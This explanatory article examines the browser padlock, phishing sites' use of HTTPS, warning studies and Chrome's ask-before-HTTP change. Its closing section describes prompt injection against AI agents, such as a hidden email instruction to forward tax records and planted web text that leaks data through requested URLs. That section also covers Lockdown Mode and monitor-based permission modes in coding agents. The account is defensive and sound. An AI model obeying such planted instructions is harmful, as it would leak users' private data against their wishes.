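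By early 2021, the share of phishing sites using HTTPS had reached 82.7%, according to PhishLabs' *Q1 2021 Threat Trends & Intelligence Report* (2021). The report also found that 62% of phishing sites abused free online services and tools. Web hosting services commonly provide HTTPS to all their customers, so a fraudster who uses one may get a padlock without requesting a certificate.

The *Phishing Activity Trends Report* (2021) from APWG, an industry group that collects reports of phishing, used PhishLabs' data and described the share of phishing sites using HTTPS as having levelled off at about 83%. The share varied widely by region, and in Brazil the company Axur found HTTPS on only 56% of phishing sites. PhishLabs also examined the sites' certificates and found that 94.5% were domain-validated. Only 11 phishing sites had EV certificates, and all were legitimate sites that attackers had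 hacked.

Newer data suggest that the share has risen further. For *PhiShark2026*, Çolhak, Demirkıran and colleagues (2026) scanned phishing pages 33,387 times between April and August 2026 and obtained certificate data in 95.4% of the scans, compared with 98.6% of 34,115 scans of apparently harmless pages. The true shares may be a little higher, because a failed attempt to collect a certificate doesn't prove that the site had none. *Phishing falls as attackers turn to AI & encryption* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found that 95.2% of phishing attempts in 2025 came through encrypted traffic. This is weaker evidence, because Zscaler counted attempts rather than sites and sells tools for inspecting such traffic.

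In June 2019, with the share still near 58%, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Exploit 'Secure' Websites In Phishing Campaigns* advised people not to trust a website just because it had a lock icon or "https" in the address bar. It recommended checking links for misspelled or wrong domains, and phoning the sender of a suspicious email instead of replying to it. The FBI acknowledged that security training had encouraged people to look for the lock, so it was asking them to unlearn earlier advice. Its notice showed some of the same confusion, describing certificates as "third-party verification that a site is secure".

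### How much a padlock reveals about a site

A padlock is evidence that a site is honest only to the extent that honest sites have one more often than fraudulent sites do. Suppose that 95% of honest sites have a padlock. In early 2019, 58% of phishing sites had one too, so an honest site was 1.64 times as likely as a phishing site to have a padlock (0.95/0.58). Someone who thought a page equally likely to be honest or fraudulent should have raised their estimate that it was honest from 50% to 62% after seeing a padlock. By early 2021, 82.7% of phishing sites had one, which lowered the ratio to 1.15 (0.95/0.827), and the padlock should have raised the same estimate only from 50% to 53%.

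The same method measures how strongly a missing padlock indicates fraud. In early 2019, 42% of phishing sites lacked a padlock, as did 5% of honest sites on the same assumption, so a missing padlock was 8.4 times as common on phishing sites. The last row of the table uses the shares from Çolhak and colleagues and treats missing certificate data as a missing padlock.

| | Honest sites with HTTPS | Phishing sites with HTTPS | A padlock favours honesty by | A missing padlock favours fraud by |
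|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2019 | 95% (assumed) | 58% | 1.64 to 1 | 8.4 to 1 |
| Early 2021 | 95% (assumed) | 82.7% | 1.15 to 1 | 3.5 to 1 |
| Mid-2026 | 98.6% | 95.4% | 1.03 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |

Small changes in the assumed share of honest sites using HTTPS have a large effect on the last column. If that share had been 98% in early 2021, a fraudulent site would have been almost nine times as likely as an honest one to lack a padlock. Either way, a missing padlock was a much better clue than a visible one, which is another argument for labelling sites without HTTPS "Not secure".

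The assumption that 95% of honest sites have a padlock is open to question. Google's figure of over 95% is a share of page loads in Chrome on Windows, so popular sites count for more. APWG's *Phishing Attacks Double in 2020 and October Shatters All-Time Monthly Records* counts each site once, and reports that 84% of phishing sites used encryption in late 2020, compared with only 66.8% of all websites. On those figures, a padlock was slight evidence of fraud, since it was 1.26 times as common on phishing sites as on websites overall.

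*TLS Certificate and Domain Feature Analysis of Phishing Domains* (Pelekoudas, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) shows the same problem within a single study of Danish (.dk) domains. It found certificates for 88.1% of popular domains, 42.6% of little-visited ones and 35.4% of phishing domains. All three shares may be too low, because the search service it used had an incomplete collection of certificates. Still, certificates turned up about 2.5 times as often for popular domains as for phishing domains, but only 1.2 times as often for little-visited ones. A certificate is therefore much weaker evidence of honesty when the alternative to a phishing site is an obscure site rather than a popular one.

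The right comparison depends on the user's situation. A customer who follows a link to what looks like her bank has to tell the real bank, which almost certainly uses HTTPS, from a copy, so a figure of 95% or more is realistic for her. Someone who finds an unknown small shop is closer to the second case and learns even less from a padlock.

A padlock that graded the quality of each site's encryption would not have helped, because phishing sites might have scored highest. *Characterizing the Trust Dilemma* (Lindkvist, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) compared 500 phishing domains that used HTTPS with other malicious domains and thousands of popular ones. The phishing domains made the most use of TLS 1.3 and of the recommended encryption methods, perhaps because fraudsters launch their sites quickly on modern hosting services that configure encryption for them.

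### What people expected from the padlock

In 2021 Chrome's researchers again asked people what the padlock meant. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues surveyed 1,880 American Chrome users recruited through a website for paid online tasks. The participants looked at pictures of an unfamiliar but legitimate online shop and answered questions about it. At the end, all of them saw the padlock and could tick as many answers as they liked about what it meant.

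The most popular answer, with 74%, was that the website is secure. Another 70% ticked the correct answer, that the connection to the website is secure, and 51% ticked that it is safe to enter data on the site. The researchers then sorted people by their whole set of answers:

- 11% expected a secure connection and nothing else.
- 59% expected a secure connection and something more.
- 30% did not expect a secure connection but did expect some other protection, such as protection from phishing.

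The paper's main finding, that 89% had misconceptions about the padlock, combines the last two groups, so most of the 89% knew what the padlock meant but also believed it meant something more. Panditrao, O'Brien and Stark of Google's Chrome team left out this detail when they announced a trial of a new icon in July 2021. They wrote that only 11% of participants could correctly identify the padlock's meaning, from which a reader could easily conclude that the other 89% had no idea what it meant.

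Some of the extra beliefs are also hard to call wrong. "The website is secure" could just mean the site uses encryption, and Chrome displayed the word "Secure" beside the padlock until 2018. Data entered on an encrypted site is at least safe from eavesdroppers. A list of plausible answers also encourages people to tick several. In the Chrome team's 2015 survey, where people had to answer in their own words, only about 3% wrote that HTTPS meant a site was trustworthy.

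The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. Participants had just spent several minutes judging whether a shop was trustworthy, which could have led them to connect the padlock with trust. They had also just seen a Chrome panel that described the connection as secure, which could have led more of them to tick the right answer. The true share of people who misunderstand the padlock is probably between 3% and 89%, and the 30% who missed its main meaning may be a more useful figure than either.

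### Buying from a shop without a padlock

The survey was also an experiment in which one group saw the shop with a padlock in the address bar, a second saw a "tune" icon, the pair of sliders that many apps use for settings, and a third saw no icon. Participants said whether they would probably continue with an order and briefly explained how they had judged the shop. Later the researchers asked where they would click to learn more about the shop's security, and showed everyone a picture of Page Info, the panel that the icon opens.

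| | Padlock | Tune icon | No icon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would probably continue the order | 74% | 53% | 50% |
| Mentioned the padlock or its absence | 44% | 23% | 26% |
| Would continue, among those who mentioned it | 89% | 21% | 17% |
| Would continue, among those who didn't | 63% | about 63% | 61% |
| Would continue after seeing Page Info, among those who had mentioned it | 94% | 78% | 78% |
| Clicked the icon, or the place where it had been, to learn more | 50% | 40% | 16% |

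(The figure of about 63% for the tune icon follows from the three figures above it.)

Among people who didn't mention the padlock, willingness to buy was practically the same in all three groups, so the whole difference came from those who did. More people mentioned the padlock when it was there than noticed when it was gone, which fits the older finding that a missing sign is harder to see. However, the researchers didn't randomly assign who mentioned the padlock, and some people who already liked the shop may have named the padlock because they needed a reason.

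Von Zezschwitz and colleagues warned that people rarely think about the lock or consciously decide to trust a site while browsing. The drop from 74% to 50% therefore probably exaggerates the effect of removing the padlock from a browser. In the 2007 experiment, nobody asked the bank customers about trust, and they logged in without the padlock.

Among participants who mentioned the padlock, 88% of those who misunderstood it thought the shop seemed trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who understood it. The difference was statistically significant, but the second group must have been small. About 280 participants saw the padlock and mentioned it, and if 11% of them understood it, that makes around thirty. Misreading the padlock may not explain the difference, because people who know exactly what it means probably also know more about online fraud, which could make them warier of any unfamiliar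 shop.

The Page Info panel restored much of the trust lost when the padlock was removed, at least among people who had noticed that it was missing. With the tune icon, their willingness to continue rose from 21% to 78%. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues took this as encouragement to make the panel easier to find. But the result is also troubling, because the panel showed only that the connection was secure and would have shown the same message on a fraudulent site. These participants seem to have concluded from an accurate message that they could trust the shop, as others did from the padlock. Better wording does not necessarily prevent false reassurance if people are looking for a reason to trust a site and the wording describes only the connection.

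### A phishing test on university IT staff

In *The Impact of Secure Transport Protocols on Phishing Efficacy*, Ma, Reynolds and colleagues tested whether padlocks help fraudsters by sending a phishing email to 266 members of a university's IT staff in March 2018. The email, supposedly from the main IT office, warned that the recipient's device might be compromised and that the university would ban it from the campus network unless the recipient logged in. The link led to illinois-abuse.com, which hosted a copy of the university's login page. A random half of the recipients got an HTTPS link and the other half an HTTP link. The page did not collect real passwords, and anyone who entered one saw an explanation of the study.

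The researchers also varied whether the email travelled over an encrypted connection, but this made little difference, and most email programs don't display it. They excluded 19 people who seemed to have seen through the test or to be playing with it.

| | HTTPS link | HTTP link | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails sent, after exclusions | 125 | 122 | |
| Detectably opened the email | 65 (52%) | 75 (61.5%) | .17 |
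| Clicked, among those who opened it | 47 (72%) | 45 (60%) | .17 |
| Entered a password, among those who clicked | 32 (68%) | 25 (55.6%) | .31 |

The paper's abstract gives 58.0% as the share of people who entered a password on the HTTPS site. This looks like a misprint, because the tables show 32 of 47 people, or 68%, and the reported p-value fits that count. With either figure, neither the difference in clicks nor that in password entries was statistically significant.

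The difference in clicks may not be real. It depends on knowing who opened the email, which the researchers detected by whether the recipient's email program loaded an image. That method misses some people, and the researchers detected fewer opens in the HTTPS group. As a share of all emails sent, clicks were almost identical in the two groups, at 37.6% with HTTPS and 36.9% with HTTP.

The password result is harder to dismiss, but very imprecise. With so few people, the data are consistent with a rate anywhere from 7 percentage points lower to 32 points higher on the HTTPS site. The researchers would have needed roughly five times as many people to reach the login page to have a good chance of detecting a true difference of 12 points.

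Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret, because in March 2018 Chrome displayed a padlock and the word "Secure" on the HTTPS version of such a page and "Not secure" on the HTTP version. More passwords entered on the HTTPS version could mean that the padlock reassured people, that the warning stopped some people, or both. Testing the padlock alone would require a version of the page with neither the padlock nor the warning.

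The participants' explanations were also inconclusive. Of the ten who entered a password and completed a follow-up survey, only five had noticed any sign of HTTP or HTTPS. The participants were IT professionals, and Ma and colleagues thought a more typical group might misunderstand HTTPS more and show a larger effect, which is reasonable but untested.

They called their results "merely suggestive". Von Zezschwitz and colleagues later cited the experiment as finding that more people clicked on phishing links or entered passwords when HTTPS indicators were present, but did not mention that chance could easily explain both differences.

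### Has the misreading caused harm?

Many people misread the padlock, but that doesn't show that it has increased the number of phishing victims. Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023), which announced the padlock's replacement, argued that the misunderstanding "is not harmless" because nearly all phishing sites use HTTPS, which qualifies them for a padlock. But nearly all honest sites use HTTPS too. Fraudsters might want it only to avoid a browser warning, as PhishLabs suggested, and their victims might never look at the address bar.

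It is still likely that the padlock has misled some people into giving away their passwords. In the survey, 44% of those who saw a padlock mentioned it when explaining how they had judged an unfamiliar shop, and these people were more willing to buy. If even a few people reason this way when they are unsure about a phishing site, the padlock reassures them when they might otherwise have stopped. This would harm people who are careful but misunderstand what the padlock means.

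The effect on the total number of victims may well be small, since so many people in the laboratory studies ignored the padlock. Phishing is common enough that even a small effect would matter, but nobody has measured it. Google was well placed to do so by comparing two random groups of Chrome users, one with the padlock and one without, and counting how often each group typed a password into a page that its filter later identified as phishing. Google's announcement contains no such comparison.

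### The tune icon

In 2021, Panditrao and colleagues announced a trial, beginning with Chrome 93, that replaced the padlock with a more neutral icon for some users. The new icon opened the same panel as the padlock, and HTTP pages kept their "Not secure" label. Companies could opt out, presumably because some had trained their staff to look for the lock. The team hoped the new icon would reduce confusion and help people find the panel's controls, such as camera permissions.

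Chromium Blog reported in May 2023, without giving numbers, that people in the trial had opened the panel more often and had not expressed confusion about the change. In the survey, by contrast, fewer people clicked the tune icon than the padlock when they wanted to learn about a shop's security. The two results are compatible, because people open the panel for many reasons besides security, and some in the trial may have clicked out of curiosity about a new symbol. Survey participants who had not mentioned the padlock were also a little more likely to click the tune icon (32%) than the padlock (26%).

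Google scheduled the permanent change for Chrome 117, in September 2023, as part of a general redesign. Google said it chose the tune icon because the icon does not suggest a site is trustworthy, looks more clickable and is already a familiar symbol for settings. Android got the new icon at the same time. On iPhones, where tapping the padlock did nothing, Google planned to remove it entirely.

Chrome moved the padlock into the panel, next to the description of the connection, where Google called it "precisely scoped". Anyone who opens the panel on a phishing site will still find a padlock and a statement that the connection is secure. As the survey suggests, some will be reassured by it. But they have to open the panel to see it, whereas the old padlock appeared on every encrypted page.

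Google also argued that the padlock was left over from a time when HTTPS was rare. Internet Explorer had once gone further and interrupted users to tell them that a connection was secure, which Google compared to an "Everything's Okay" alarm in *The Simpsons*. When nearly all sites are encrypted, including dishonest ones, a padlock gives people almost no information that helps them choose between sites. They lose little if it is removed, provided that the browser still marks unencrypted sites. This argument doesn't depend on proof that the padlock harmed people, and it holds even if the true share of people who misunderstand the padlock is much lower than 89%.

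Replacing the padlock may make people distrust honest sites for a while. In the survey, some participants refused to buy from an honest shop because the padlock was missing, and one explained that the site wasn't trustworthy because it had no lock symbol before the address. This reaction should fade as people find that every site looks the same, but small shops that customers don't know would probably suffer most in the meantime. Google published no sales figures from its trial that would show whether they did.

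### Other browsers

Other browser makers did not follow Chrome at once. Apple removed the lock from Safari's address bar in 2025, according to the website Manual do Usuário. Mozilla turned Firefox's lock grey in 2019 but kept it, and people who believe a lock means a site is honest can believe the same of a grey one.

Microsoft considered a change at about the same time as Google. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues cited a news report that Microsoft might replace the lock in Edge to avoid confusion, though the report is evidence of an experiment rather than a decision. While browsers differ, someone who has learned from Chrome to expect no padlock can open another browser, see one beside a shop's address and mistake it for a special mark of approval.

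## 2020–2026: secure connections become the default

By about 2020 nearly all pages opened in Chrome used HTTPS, and the share then barely rose. Most of the remaining HTTP pages already carried a "Not secure" label, but this had evidently not led their owners to switch. Browser makers therefore began to change the connection itself. When a user follows an HTTP link, the main browsers now try HTTPS first. If that works, the page arrives encrypted without the user having to notice or understand anything. Since October 2026 Chrome has also asked permission by default before falling back to HTTP on a public site.

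### Why a label can come too late

Suppose a customer types example.com into an older browser. The browser requests the page over HTTP, and the server redirects it to https://www.example.com. The browser then displays the encrypted page. The customer never sees a "Not secure" label, because the HTTP step lasts a fraction of a second and displays no page.

An attacker on the same café Wi-Fi can answer a user's unencrypted first request in place of the real server and redirect the user to a copy of the site at another domain. The copy can have a valid certificate, so the browser doesn't label it "Not secure". Unless a phishing filter blocks the copy, the user's only protection is to read the address.

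Thompson and colleagues wrote in Google's October 2025 plan for Chrome that many of the remaining HTTP connections were invisible in this way. They added that software for hijacking such connections is readily available, and that attackers had already used HTTP to compromise people's devices in a targeted attack. An attacker needs only one unencrypted connection, so users are still at risk even though 95% of connections are encrypted.

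Even on an ordinary HTTP page, the label appears only after the browser has sent its request and received a reply that someone may have altered. In *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) considered this the most serious limitation of labels, worse than people overlooking them.

### Asking before connecting

Chromium's *Adapting your website for Chrome’s “Ask-before-HTTP” warning* explains to site owners what Chrome now does:

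1. Chrome tries to connect over HTTPS, even if the user followed an HTTP link.
2. If the connection works, Chrome loads the page and displays no message.
3. If it fails and Chrome believes the site may work over HTTP, Chrome asks the user before connecting that way. The user can go back or continue.
4. If the user continues, Chrome remembers the permission for 15 days, and each new visit to the site renews it.

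Chrome doesn't offer HTTP if the user explicitly asked for an HTTPS address, or if the site has instructed browsers to use only HTTPS. The user gets an ordinary error page instead.

The third step matters because an attacker can make the HTTPS connection fail. If the browser then fell back to HTTP without asking, the attacker would get the unencrypted connection they wanted. Chrome's prompt lets the user refuse, but Chrome can't determine whether the failure came from an attacker or from an old server, which is the usual cause.

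The warning can also be puzzling. If a site supports HTTPS at www.example.com but not at example.com, someone who types the shorter name gets a warning, clicks through it and arrives at an encrypted page. The warning was correct, because the first connection was unencrypted, but it probably looks like a mistake to the user. Several unencrypted redirects along the way may trigger several warnings.

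### Do people heed an interruption?

Google's change rests on the assumption that people react more to full-page warnings than to labels. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reviewed early laboratory studies, in which participants often ignored warnings. In 2009, Sunshine and colleagues asked 100 people to look up information and showed them warnings about faulty certificates along the way. On their banks' websites, 90% of participants clicked through the warning in Firefox 2 and in Internet Explorer 7, compared with 55% in Firefox 3, which had a more complicated warning. The rates were slightly higher on a university library's site.

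These figures probably overstate how careless people are at home. When other researchers repeated the study, more than 40% of participants said that being in a laboratory had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In the 2007 bank experiment, 53% of all participants clicked through the full-page warning, but only 36% of those using their own accounts did.

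Akhawe and Felt studied warnings outside the laboratory, using records from people who had agreed to share data with Mozilla or Google. The records covered over 25 million warnings in the spring and early summer of 2013. The table gives the share that people clicked through.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site may install malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Suspected phishing site | 9.1% | 18.0% |
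| Faulty certificate | 33.0% (test version) | 70.2% |

The malware and phishing warnings were almost never false alarms, so people who turned back were nearly always right. These are good results for a security measure that depends on users, and far better than anything researchers had found for the padlock or the extended-validation badge.

Certificate warnings are harder to judge because they appear both when someone is intercepting the connection and when a site's owner has misconfigured the server, and browsers usually can't distinguish the two. Someone who clicks through may be reckless or may have correctly recognised a false alarm.

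The gap between 33% and 70% also exaggerates the difference in behaviour. Firefox remembered a decision to continue by default, while Chrome asked every time. Akhawe and Felt gave the example of a user who encounters two sites with faulty certificates, leaves the first and visits the second nine times. In Firefox she would see two warnings and click through one, a rate of 50%. In Chrome the same behaviour would mean ten warnings and nine click-throughs, a rate of 90%. Chrome also refused to let people continue to some important sites, such as PayPal, and those warnings were not counted. Akhawe and Felt estimated that this exclusion could explain up to 15 points of the gap.

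### Obeying a warning without understanding it

Chrome's team then redesigned its certificate warning. In a mid-2014 field experiment reported in *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues randomly assigned users of Chrome's test versions to one of four warnings. The new text replaced references to certificates and operating systems with a warning that attackers might be trying to steal the user's information from the site, such as passwords or credit card details. The new design had a bright blue button for going back and hid the link for continuing, which had been equally prominent, behind the word "Advanced".

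| Text | Design | Share of warnings that people heeded |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

Changing the layout of the choices nearly doubled the share of people who turned back, while clearer text made little difference. Google released the grey version in Chrome 37, and the share among ordinary users rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% about four months later, so novelty can't explain much of the improvement.

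People did not understand the new warning well, though. In a separate survey, Felt and colleagues asked what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking email, and offered two answers, malware or a hacker reading the email. The share who correctly chose the hacker rose from 37.7% with the old Chrome text to 49.2% with the new text, which is about what random guessing would produce. When the warning was for a bank's site, only 18% said that bank statements alone were at risk, and 65% thought the hacker could also see their photos, their films and the documents on their computer.

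Felt and colleagues had regarded understanding as the more important goal and called this result disappointing. A warning can still protect people who misunderstand it, as long as turning back is the right choice, whereas someone who misreads a padlock as proof that the site is honest carries on.

Felt and colleagues didn't know which warnings in the experiment came from real attacks, so they could not say whether people turned back more often when the attack was real. The same weakness affects Google's new HTTP warning. Felt's team also worried that some people might miss the hidden link and switch to another browser to continue.

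### Warnings that people see too often

Akhawe and Felt found signs that people pay less attention to warnings they see often. In Chrome, 56% of certificate warnings were about certificates from an authority the browser didn't trust. People clicked through 81.8% of these warnings and made about half of their decisions within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates caused 17.6% of warnings. People clicked through 57.4% of those and took longer to decide, with half of the decisions made within 2.7 seconds.

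Nobody assigned people at random to see more or fewer warnings, so frequency may not be the cause. A site with an untrusted certificate has usually had one from the start, so its regular visitors expect the warning, whereas a certificate that expires overnight surprises them. Untrusted certificates might also be more common on unimportant sites. Akhawe and Felt doubted this explanation, because people in Firefox confirmed their decision to continue at similar rates whatever the certificate error. They advised designers to work out how many warnings people would see before adding a new one.

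Chrome's team had already waited for HTTPS to spread before labelling every HTTP page, and a full-page warning is far more intrusive than a label. Thompson and colleagues thought interrupting people on every HTTP page would be "quite disruptive" even in 2025, because most Chrome users still opened such pages regularly.

### Exempting routers and familiar sites

One way Google reduced the number of warnings was to exempt private addresses in Chrome, such as 192.168.0.1, which often leads to a home router's settings page, or "intranet/" on a company's network. It is hard to get a certificate that browsers trust for these addresses. Millions of routers share the same address, so a certificate authority can't check that any one owner controls it. The risk is also lower, because an attacker would have to be on the same local network.

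This exemption covers a large part of the remaining HTTP page loads. On Windows, HTTPS accounted for 95% of all page loads and 98% of those from public sites. On Linux, which many developers use, the figures were 84% and nearly 97%. If practically all private pages use HTTP, private addresses accounted for about three fifths of HTTP page loads on Windows and five sixths on Linux. Mozilla (2025) found a similar pattern in Firefox, where 7.9% of page loads could not move to HTTPS. Of all page loads, 5.5% were such pages on the local network and 2.4% were insecure connections to the wider internet.

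The other measure is to remember a user's permission for a site for 15 days after each visit. Someone who reads an old hobby forum every day sees one warning instead of hundreds a year, while someone who visits once a month sees a warning each time because the permission has expired.

The remembered permission applies to the site, and Chromium's guide doesn't mention limiting it to the network where the user gave it. A person who approved the forum at home would then get no new warning at an airport, where an attacker on the network is more likely. Google accepted some risk on familiar sites so that people would still take warnings seriously on unfamiliar ones, which seems a reasonable choice given how quickly people dismiss repeated warnings.

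Google tested the arrangement on a small percentage of users in Chrome 141. The median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and the user at the 95th percentile saw fewer than three.

Google also contacted the companies responsible for the most HTTP page loads. Many used HTTP only to redirect people to HTTPS pages, and many of these companies had never given switching any attention, though it was not especially hard. Some device makers had a better reason for keeping HTTP. Their setup pages on the public web may need to send unencrypted commands to a router or printer at a private address, and browsers block such requests from HTTPS pages. Chrome recently began to allow them if the user gives permission, so these makers can encrypt their setup pages too.

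### The releases of 2026

Chrome had offered the warning since 2022 through a setting called "Always Use Secure Connections", which users had to switch on themselves. Under the October 2025 plan, Chrome 147 would switch it on in April 2026 for the more than one billion people who had chosen Enhanced Safe Browsing, and Chrome 154 would switch it on for everyone else in October 2026.

On 21 October 2026 DeBlasio and colleagues announced that Chrome's warning about insecure websites was now on by default for all users. Enhanced Safe Browsing users had received it in the first stage, earlier that year. Oberoi (2026) reported in *Google Chrome is done warning you about insecure websites after the fact* that the change covers computers and phones and that users can still turn the warning off. Companies can exempt particular sites for their staff or extend the warning to private addresses.

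Pogorelec (2026), in *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt*, quoted Google's early figures from the release. Nearly 95% of desktop users see no HTTP warning in a given week, and fewer than 1% see three or more. Phone users see warnings even less often. The warnings appear to be rarer than in the Chrome 141 trial, perhaps because some of the companies that Google contacted had switched to HTTPS.

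Thompson and colleagues did not report how many people in the trial turned back at the HTTP warning. The share may well be lower than for Chrome's certificate warning. The picture of the HTTP warning in their plan shows the buttons "Continue to site" and "Return" side by side, whereas the 2014 redesign succeeded partly because it hid the option to continue. A gentler design makes sense for a warning that will usually be a false alarm, but it also makes a real attack easier to click through.

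To prepare for attacks by quantum computers, Google plans to make Chrome stop trusting certificate authorities' keys that use a signature method called ECDSA P-256 on 15 March 2027, according to its *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December. Sites whose certificates depend on such a key will need new ones, and visitors to any site that misses the deadline will see a full-page warning. If many sites miss it, people will again have a reason to think that certificate warnings usually result from administrative lapses.

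### Firefox, Safari and Edge

Firefox has tried HTTPS first for all page loads since version 136, released in March 2025. Jürgens (2025) noted in *Intent to ship: HTTPS-First / HTTPS Upgrades* that Firefox had already done this in private windows for several years. If HTTPS fails, Firefox automatically falls back to HTTP. On sites that support HTTPS, trying it first protects people from someone who only listens on the network, but not from an attacker who blocks the encrypted connection.

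Firefox users can get protection like Chrome's by turning on HTTPS-Only Mode, which asks before every insecure connection. Mozilla's *Firefox connection upgrades* explains that this mode is off by default because people may find its frequent prompts frustrating. Google had the same concern, so it exempted private addresses and made Chrome remember permissions. Google's figures suggest that Mozilla could now do something similar without annoying many people.

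Safari and Edge also try HTTPS first and offer optional warnings about insecure connections. Safari's setting caused trouble for some developers at first. Johnson (2024), in *Safari 18.2 non-secure site connections warning blocks localhost*, reported that with the setting on, Safari blocked a page served from his own computer and gave him no way to continue. Chrome treats such pages as secure because their data never crosses a network.

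Chrome was the first of the largest browsers to enable this protection by default for all users. Google called it the first browser to do so, but small privacy-focused browsers such as Tor Browser had done so earlier. Android Authority's *Say goodbye to unsafe websites as Chrome makes key decision* (2025) had already noted similar modes in other browsers.

Apple removed Safari's padlock in version 18.4. The team behind Safari's engine, quoted in Manual do Usuário, explained that secure connections had become normal, at 87% of the total, and that the lock could create "a false sense of trustworthiness".

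### What the programme achieved

The clearest achievement is the wider use of encryption. Far fewer people now send passwords or read pages over connections that a stranger can tamper with, and they benefit whether or not they notice an icon. Browser makers share the credit with hosting companies and providers of free certificates.

It is much less clear whether people became more careful, or lost less money to fraud, after browsers removed the reassuring signs, and Google's plan doesn't resolve this. Thompson and colleagues wrote that the Chrome 141 trial was meant to confirm that the setting "keeps users safer without burdening them with excessive warnings", but the results they gave were counts of warnings, which measure only the burden. The early figures from the October release are also counts of warnings. They are good evidence that Chrome can ask before using HTTP without pestering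 people, but they don't measure attacks prevented, accounts stolen or money lost.

Chrome's 2019 experiment on the extended-validation badge lasted two weeks, and participants in the 2021 padlock survey answered questions about an imaginary purchase. Neither study followed people long enough to show whether they developed better habits, such as reading the address.

Total fraud losses would not answer the question either, because they also depend on how many phishing emails criminals send, how well filters catch them and how banks handle suspicious payments, all of which changed over the same years.

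Asking users before connecting over HTTP is unlikely to reduce phishing much. Nearly all phishing pages now have certificates, so Chrome connects to them over HTTPS and shows no warning. The warning protects people from attackers on the network, who are probably a much rarer threat to most users than fraudulent emails.

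## 2025–2026: safety modes and risk labels appear on AI agents

HTTPS protects a web page in transit but doesn't make its contents safe, and an AI agent may act on those contents. Agents can read pages, emails and files, and then run commands, send messages or buy things for the user. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text in this material to make the agent follow their instructions instead of the user's. For example, an email might contain a hidden instruction to forward the user's tax records to a stranger.

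AI companies can't yet guarantee that their models will ignore planted text, so they also restrict what agents can do and label those restrictions. A label may mean that the agent can't reach the live internet, that it runs in a sandbox (an area isolated from the rest of the computer), that it must ask before acting, or that somebody has checked an add-on it uses. A sandbox limits the damage when an agent does something wrong, whereas an approval prompt helps only if the user spots the problem.

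### Lockdown Mode

On 13 February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* announced both features and described Lockdown Mode as an optional setting for "a small set of highly security-conscious users", such as executives. At first only organisations could get it, and their administrators decided which members would use it.

Lockdown Mode is meant to stop private data from leaving ChatGPT. An attacker can hide text in a web page so that, when a user asks ChatGPT to summarise the page, it opens an address on the attacker's site that has the user's private details written into it. The request alone would deliver the details. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The mode also switches off file downloads, long automated research and ChatGPT's agent mode, so part of the protection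 comes from users losing access to the agent. Fixed rules enforce these limits, so the protection doesn't depend on an AI model recognising an attack.

On 4 June 2026 OpenAI began extending the mode to personal accounts. People who turn it on see the words "LOCKDOWN MODE" in the box where they type, and can click them to turn the mode off for one chat. The help page, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, lists what the label does not cover:

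- Planted text can still reach the model through a stored page or an uploaded file, and can make its answer wrong.
- Data may still leak through connected apps. In organisations, administrators choose which apps stay on, so the same label can stand for different amounts of protection.
- The mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.
- It doesn't change ChatGPT's memory or whether OpenAI may use conversations to improve its models.

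Someone who had read only the label could easily expect "lockdown" to include all of these.

The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, approved of Lockdown Mode's design. He has argued that data theft requires an AI system to have private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Lockdown Mode restricts the last of these without relying on another AI model that an attacker could also fool. But he inferred from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker. OpenAI had said most users don't need the mode. Both can be right, because most people are less likely targets and ChatGPT has other protections that are always on.

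### "Elevated Risk" labels

The second label is a negative indicator. OpenAI now puts the words "Elevated Risk" on a few capabilities in ChatGPT, its browser Atlas and Codex. For example, a developer giving Codex internet access sees the label on the settings screen, with an explanation of what will change, what could go wrong and when such access is appropriate. The label doesn't block anything, but the same screen lets the developer limit Codex to chosen domains. Like Firefox's message in password fields, the label appears where the user makes the relevant decision.

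OpenAI plans to remove the "Elevated Risk" label from a capability once it decides that better security has "sufficiently mitigated those risks for general use". It did not name a test or a threshold, so users will have to rely on its judgement. Chrome's "Not secure" label, by contrast, disappears when a site switches to HTTPS, which anyone can check.

### Permission modes in coding agents

Programmers were among the first to let agents work for long periods, and the makers of coding agents have developed the most detailed labels. Anthropic's Claude Code shows its current permission mode in a status bar. In Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code, users choose a permission level from a menu in the chat box, according to Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development*. GitHub (2026) lists three levels for its agent Copilot in the editor, including Autopilot, which is in preview.

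| Label | What the software enforces | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| "manual mode on" (Claude Code) | The agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network | The user approves something harmful |
| "auto mode on" (Claude Code) | A second AI model reviews actions and blocks those it judges dangerous | The second model misses something |
| "bypass permissions on" (Claude Code) | Only the user's own blocking rules and a few safeguards against the most destructive actions | The agent makes a mistake or obeys planted text, and nothing stops it |
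| Default Approvals (Copilot) | The agent asks whenever the settings require it | The user approves something harmful |
| Bypass Approvals (Copilot) | The agent stops only for questions it needs answered to continue | As with Claude Code's bypass mode |
| Autopilot (Copilot) | The agent approves its own actions and works until it finishes | As above, with the user even less involved |

Auto mode is the newest of the Claude Code modes in the table. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it as a preview on 24 March, and it has since become the normal starting mode for Claude Code in a terminal. By default, a second model blocks actions such as sending sensitive data to outsiders, running newly downloaded code and permanently deleting files that existed before the session. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

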